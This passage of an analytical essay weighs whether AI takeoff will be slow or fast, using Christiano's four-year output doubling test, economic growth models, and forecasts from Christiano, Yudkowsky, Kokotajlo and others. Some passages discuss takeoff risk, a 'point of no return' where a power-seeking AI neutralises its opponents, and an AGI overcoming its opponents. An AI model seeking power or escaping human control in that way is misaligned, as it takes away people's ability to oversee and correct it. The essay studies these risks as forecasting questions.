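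The distinction doesn't matter for the doubling test, because world output includes investment. But it does matter for the claim that weaker AI will transform the world, because a construction boom is evidence of what investors expect AI to do rather than of what it has already done. Still, a slow takeoff would presumably start with a boom like this one. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) mentions investment commitments of $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate project. That is ten times the sum that Yudkowsky said should move an observer slightly towards Christiano's view, although he meant money actually spent on a single AGI project.

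World output is far from doubling in four years. The IMF's figures show it growing 3.5% in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, or about 6.7% over the two years. To double over 2025–2028, it would then have to grow about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If the IMF is also right about 2027, output would have to grow 81% in 2028 alone, and a four-year doubling starting in 2027 would need growth of about 25% in each of its last three years. This does not refute Christiano's prediction that a four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, since neither has happened. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, had not expected large effects on GDP or employment by now.

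### Weak links and slow adoption

AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, but productivity is growing at an ordinary rate. The economist Charles Jones thinks that "weak links", tasks that hold back all the others until they are automated too, can explain this sort of gap. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

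Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, express the idea with the production function

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Unlimited output of all tasks but one still leaves total output finite.

If σ is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight, total output is proportional to 1 divided by the average of 1/Yᵢ. If AI makes half the tasks unlimited and free while the rest stay as they were, output only doubles. At 90% of tasks it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks to be automated. The gain also depends heavily on what the displaced workers do. If AI took over half the tasks and the displaced workers all moved to the other half and doubled its output,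 total output would quadruple.

Software, where AI's measured progress has been especially fast, is about 2% of American GDP. By the same reasoning, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American history since 1950. In their model, if AI continues the general pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, output explodes, but not until around 2060. The history behind these results is uncertain, because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

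Adoption causes a further delay. Firms had to reorganise before they gained much from the steam engine or the electric dynamo, and reorganising can reduce output for a while. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but think growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years.

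Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things at once. Firms across the whole economy must automate quickly. Consumers must keep spending heavily on what firms have automated, rather than shift their money to personal care, scarce land or other things that AI cannot make more plentiful. There must be buyers for the extra output and firms willing to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Automated research must make technology itself improve explosively. Moll and Imas have bet that American output per person will not grow by 15% in any year through 2033. If they are right that growth will stay below 10%, advanced economies will fall well short of the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires.

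### Two models with faster growth

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, combines weak links and gradual adoption in a single model of the American economy up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of the AI company Anthropic. It sets σ at 0.5 and does not assign probabilities to its three scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
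|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all work done with AI. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports this share as 4%, 12% and nearly a third. The model's starting point for mid-2026 is only 1.4% (10% of 14%). Almost all the difference between the scenarios arises after 2027, so today's ordinary growth is compatible with all of them.

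Even in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, American output in 2030 is only 49% above its 2024 level, so it does not double in four years. Faster discovery adds less than 1% to labour productivity in the model, which omits some of the feedback between research and automation. According to the paper, however, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, as well as quick adoption.

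The model also leaves out some things that could raise growth further. Anthropic mentions highly capable robots and the extra demand from building data centres. That demand is the part of AI's effect most visible in current statistics. Several reviewers also thought the model might underestimate how much AI speeds up technological progress.

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE* (2025), gives investment a much larger role. Spending on chips and research produces computing power, which automates tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

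With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. Potlogea and Ho then tried to lower the model's growth by assuming that investors were unsure how much AI could automate, that developers captured only part of the value of their research, and that displaced workers never found other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

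The difference between GATE and the Anthropic model comes mostly from how soon AI might automate work, rather than from weak links. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which is close to 0.5, and the two models roughly agree on growth when AI does 30% of the work, with about 15% in one and just over 20% in the other. On timing, GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and in the default simulation world output grows 23% in 2027. That growth rate is nearly seven times the IMF's forecast, and Potlogea and Ho call it extremely unlikely, so GATE is better evidence about the effects of widespread automation than about its timing.

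### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that world output is a poor measure of takeoff. He thought the event that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. Better AI would cause both growth and loss of control, but the two may require different abilities and follow after different delays. An AI seeking power only has to neutralise its opponents, whereas raising world output requires firms to put machines to work in most of the world's industries. Kokotajlo compared this to European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

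According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies could deploy AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so they would have time to profit from each version before a much better one existed. Adoption has been a little faster than forecast. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. But the time horizons of recent models have been doubling every three or four months, so a company that takes a year to deploy a model will be several doublings behind the newest ones.

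Kokotajlo also described worlds in which the doubling test would mislead. In one, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and suddenly produces an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. The AGI is clever enough to overcome its opponents but too expensive to change the economy quickly. If annual growth then rises to 10%, 20%, 25% and 25% over four years, output doubles in that time and the world passes the test despite the sudden jump in capability.

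In the other scenario, AI improves steadily and everyone can foresee it, but robots and self-driving cars take years to spread. By the time they have spread, far better AI has arrived, and economic growth rises from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30%. This scenario fails the test even though AI progress is continuous.

Steady progress can also fail Christiano's test even if adoption is immediate. Christiano has considered a simple model in which AI can fully replace people, so that world output is AI's output plus everyone else's. If everyone else's output grows 3% a year and AI's triples annually, the first one-year doubling begins when the two are nearly equal. By then, total output has more than doubled over the previous four years, so this path passes the test. It would fail if AI's output grew more than about 3.2-fold a year.

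AI revenue has been growing faster than that. It grew about 4.6-fold a year between Christiano's guess of $1 billion in 2023 and Todd's $100 billion in mid-2026, though the two figures don't cover quite the same companies. If AI's output kept growing at that rate, it would be 37% as large as the rest of the economy when the first one-year doubling began, and total output would have risen by only 54% in the preceding four years. Christiano's 2023 argument counts rapid revenue growth in favour of slow takeoff, but if that growth continued for long enough, takeoff would not be slow by his 2018 test.

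Christiano has reason to expect more gradual growth because people and AI will probably produce more together than they would separately, at least for a while. AI should therefore raise output noticeably while its own share is still small. Revenue growth may also slow as AI companies run short of chips, electricity or customers.

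## How Christiano, Yudkowsky and forecasters now judge the question

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 16 November 2026, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI development does not slow. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that time closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if companies go at full speed without precautions.

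Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also sits on its safety committee but was speaking as a private citizen.

### What Christiano's forecast rests on

His main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI research. According to Constantin, he points to METR's report on Anthropic and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) covers a lecture he gave in Toronto the week before. He argued that the advances AI brought to mathematics in October surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He admitted that machine learning is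 messier and more limited by computing power, though companies are also investing far more in automating it.

The difference he admits is large. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas researchers must test a new training method on expensive chips. METR's finding is more direct evidence, but it covers only one company.

The surge in mathematics is also awkward for the claim of continuous progress, because a decade of mathematics in a month is about as large a jump as the one Christiano calculated for AlphaZero. But a jump in results need not mean a jump in ability. A steadily improving model will solve few open problems until it is about as good as the people who have already tried them, and then it may solve many. Yudkowsky meant this sort of thing when he said that smooth changes can have abrupt consequences.

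Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Christiano was talking about how the world would get through the transition, which he thinks will probably require slowing AI development somehow, so this doesn't contradict his 2018 claim about capabilities. Mowshowitz finds the world Christiano now describes remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing. That seems right about the intelligence explosion but less so about the economy, since in 2018 Christiano expected growth of around 50% a year some years before the most powerful AI arrived.

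Christiano said he was generally very happy with many of his past AI predictions. One exception was his olympiad forecast, because AI progressed faster than he expected. His economic predictions are still unresolved.

### What it would mean for the doubling test

In one hypothetical path, superintelligence arrives in November 2027, and world output grows 3.4% that year, as the IMF forecasts, then 30% in 2028, and doubles in 2029. This path fails the doubling test because output grows only about 43% over 2025–2028, the four years before the one-year doubling. This conclusion comes from calculating the test's result, not from Christiano.

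However, his one-in-three figure is not the chance of failing the test. Superintelligence might arrive in 2028, leaving hardly any more time for a four-year doubling beforehand, or it might arrive in 2027 but take years to affect output.

The same scenario would count more directly against the claim that weaker AI transforms the world first. In 2023 Christiano said the most realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without making predictions about existing systems was to believe that AGI was very near and that the impact of weaker AI couldn't grow quickly enough to become large before then. His new forecast makes the first belief much easier to hold, and the second would probably be true as well. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing 4.6-fold a year from the $100 billion that Todd reports for July 2026, it would reach about $770 billion by November 2027, less than 1% of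 world output.

Patel also asked why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that progress had doubled. At threefold growth, revenue would reach only about $430 billion by that date. Someone who expected a fast takeoff would predict a widening gap between what AI can do and what it earns. Such a gap would also weaken Christiano's 2023 argument that rising revenue was evidence for a slow takeoff. But revenue is an imperfect guide to what AI can do, because companies may be short of chips or keep their best models for their own research.

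Christiano's 2018 argument assumed that companies would profit from each version of AI before a much better one existed. In the interview, he explains why people could have very little chance of controlling even an AI that was trained entirely inside a data centre and had not yet spread through the economy.

Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Otherwise, a company that slowed down for safety might lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. Constantin reports that Christiano expects better security to take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. In the scenario to which he gives a one-in-three chance, superintelligence could arrive before that work was finished.

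### Yudkowsky's easy and hard calls

In March 2023, about two weeks after the release of GPT-4, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would get. His surprise counts against his 2021 expectation that GPT-style models would need a large change of architecture before they really understood what they were doing. It has little bearing on whether capabilities jump, because a steady trend can also go further than someone expected.

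*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, but hard to predict where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome of building superintelligence is easy to predict, while the timing and the route are hard.

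On these terms, years of smooth progress neither support nor count against Yudkowsky's view of how things end, though they count somewhat against anyone who expected breaks in the trend along the way. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that events had fit his views better than those of the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in an earlier debate about sudden self-improvement. But Hanson's forecasts differed from Christiano's, so this is little evidence for Yudkowsky over Christiano.

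Yudkowsky had said he would defer to superforecasters on most near-term questions, but Todd found that they and the general public underestimated the past 18 months of progress more than anyone else. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

### Whether takeoff has already begun

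In 2025, commenters on a short forum post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether takeoff had started. One side said it had, because models were already better than most people in some areas and were making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Takeoff used to mean the time between AGI and superintelligence, but that definition did not cover AI so uneven that it could do many things people had expected only of AGI without being AGI.

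The other side argued that, by Christiano's criterion, takeoff had not started because world output had not doubled or even visibly accelerated. There had therefore been little chance to observe its speed. If takeoff had begun, it had done so before the world was transformed, and Christiano would call that fast. The person who made this argument did not expect superintelligence soon, and claimed only that anyone who did should call the takeoff fast.

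This reading of the 2018 essay seems right. The essay's central claim was about the state of the world when very powerful AI arrives, and uneven abilities do not change that. Christiano's new forecast also makes the condition more relevant than it was in 2025, because he now sees a substantial chance that superintelligence will arrive while the economy still looks ordinary.

In another forum exchange, after the olympiad bet ended, participants disagreed about how surprising the economic record was. One thought AI's effects were surprisingly small for such capable models. This participant argued that if people in 2021 had known that Yudkowsky would win the bet, and that the winning models would be general and widely available, they would have expected the doubling test to have a clear result by now.

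The reply was that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of American GDP and tripling every year. The respondent thought Christiano had once expected annual revenue to exceed $10 trillion before AI could easily take over the world, but had since moved away from that view. More than $1 trillion by that point still seemed likely, which would be closer to Christiano's picture than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale. But if superintelligence arrives by November 2027, revenue will probably not have reached even $1 trillion.

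Cotra argued in February 2026 for measuring takeoff by physical technology. Such a measure would give little weight to a surge in mathematics or software that left factories and power stations unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related distinction in *Quickly, There's No Time*: an AI forecast may refer to the date when an AI with certain abilities exists, when it affects the physical world, or when people can no longer change the outcome.

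The choice of measure can reverse the verdict. Suppose AI improves ever faster but without a jump, and becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. Suppose also that world output grows 3.4% that year, 25% in each of the next three years, and 100% in 2031.

| Measure of takeoff | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps in capability | None | Continuous |
| Change in the world before superintelligence | Growth is still 3.4% | Fast |
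| Doubling test | Output doubles over 2027–2030, before the one-year doubling in 2031 | Slow |
| Physical technology | Most of the change comes over several years after 2027 | Slower than the change in software |

In this scenario, weaker AI hardly changes the economy, and the world passes the doubling test because the economy then reacts slowly to superintelligence. Christiano's prediction would come true for a different reason than the one he gave.

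### A different kind of AI

Byrnes disagrees with Christiano mostly about facts. In 2025 Byrnes argued that language models will not lead to superintelligence, and that a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the brain does, could arrive suddenly. He guessed that once this AI did anything impressive, making it superintelligent might take thirty person-years of research or fewer, which a team of fifteen could do in two years. If he is right, the smooth progress of language models is little help in predicting how takeoff will go.

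Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions also applies to the new kind of AI. Large companies would be looking for such a discovery and would have language models to help them develop it. Byrnes's argument therefore works only if the early versions are nearly useless, or if superintelligence follows too soon for anyone to exploit them. The chimpanzee problem raises the same issue about evolution rather than a research programme.

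Reasoning models are the closest recent precedent, and they support Christiano's view because a rival company matched them within months. But they were language models with additional training, so other companies already had most of what they needed to copy them. A method that relied little on language models might spread more slowly.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as transforming the world. In the 2023 exchange about revenue, Byrnes suggested that AI short of AGI might level off after having as much impact as the internet, cars or the printing press. That would be enormous by ordinary standards, but Byrnes thought it would do little to change how people should prepare for AGI, since people trying to make AGI go well in a world without the internet would be doing much the same things. He also pointed out that slow takeoff matters partly because it suggests that smaller failures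 will come first and resemble the later, more dangerous ones. If AGI is a different kind of system, the failures of language models may not prepare people well for it, however much money the models make.

### The forecasters

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two estimates of the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil, formerly a researcher at Epoch AI, puts it at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online games shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

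Erdil's forecast leaves much more time for the economic effects Christiano predicted. If full automation comes in 2040, partial automation has more than a decade to raise growth, and a four-year doubling of output could easily happen in that time. Erdil's reasons may be those in a 2025 Epoch piece, where he and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. Fully automating research would require a wide range of skills, and an AI that had them could do many other jobs. This supports Christiano's claim about large effects before AGI, but the support depends on the order of automation, and companies are now deliberately automating AI research first.

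Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, depicted a much shorter takeoff in its *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, they calculated, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without accounting for AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. By July, new data had raised their preliminary estimate of the pace to about 75%. The same calculation, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, then gives a takeoff from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

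The project has since moved its dates closer. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that the project now estimates an intelligence explosion starting in 2027. Mowshowitz disagrees slightly, putting the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would find it surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also notes that when a process is accelerating, a small error in the estimated acceleration can move the forecast date a great deal.

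A takeoff of a year to eighteen months is too short to include a four-year doubling of economic output, unless growth has already risen or the economy lags well behind AI. This conclusion doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *AI 2027* and Christiano both describe AI getting gradually better at research, and differ mainly in how long this takes.

These forecasts rely on much of the same evidence, so the fact that several forecasters changed their views in one month is weaker evidence than it looks. jefftk says that the AI Futures Project was responding to recent progress in automating AI research, including METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Christiano also cites. Mowshowitz says that many other people reconsidered their dates after the same report, and asks why they had not believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. If companies are only scaling up newer training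 methods from a small base, which they can't do for long, the acceleration may be temporary, in which case all of these forecasts have moved too far.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities do not differ hugely. An explosion before 2029 will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by a factor of at least 2.5. If none comes by then, that will favour Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6, and there will still be time for Christiano's four-year doubling to come first.
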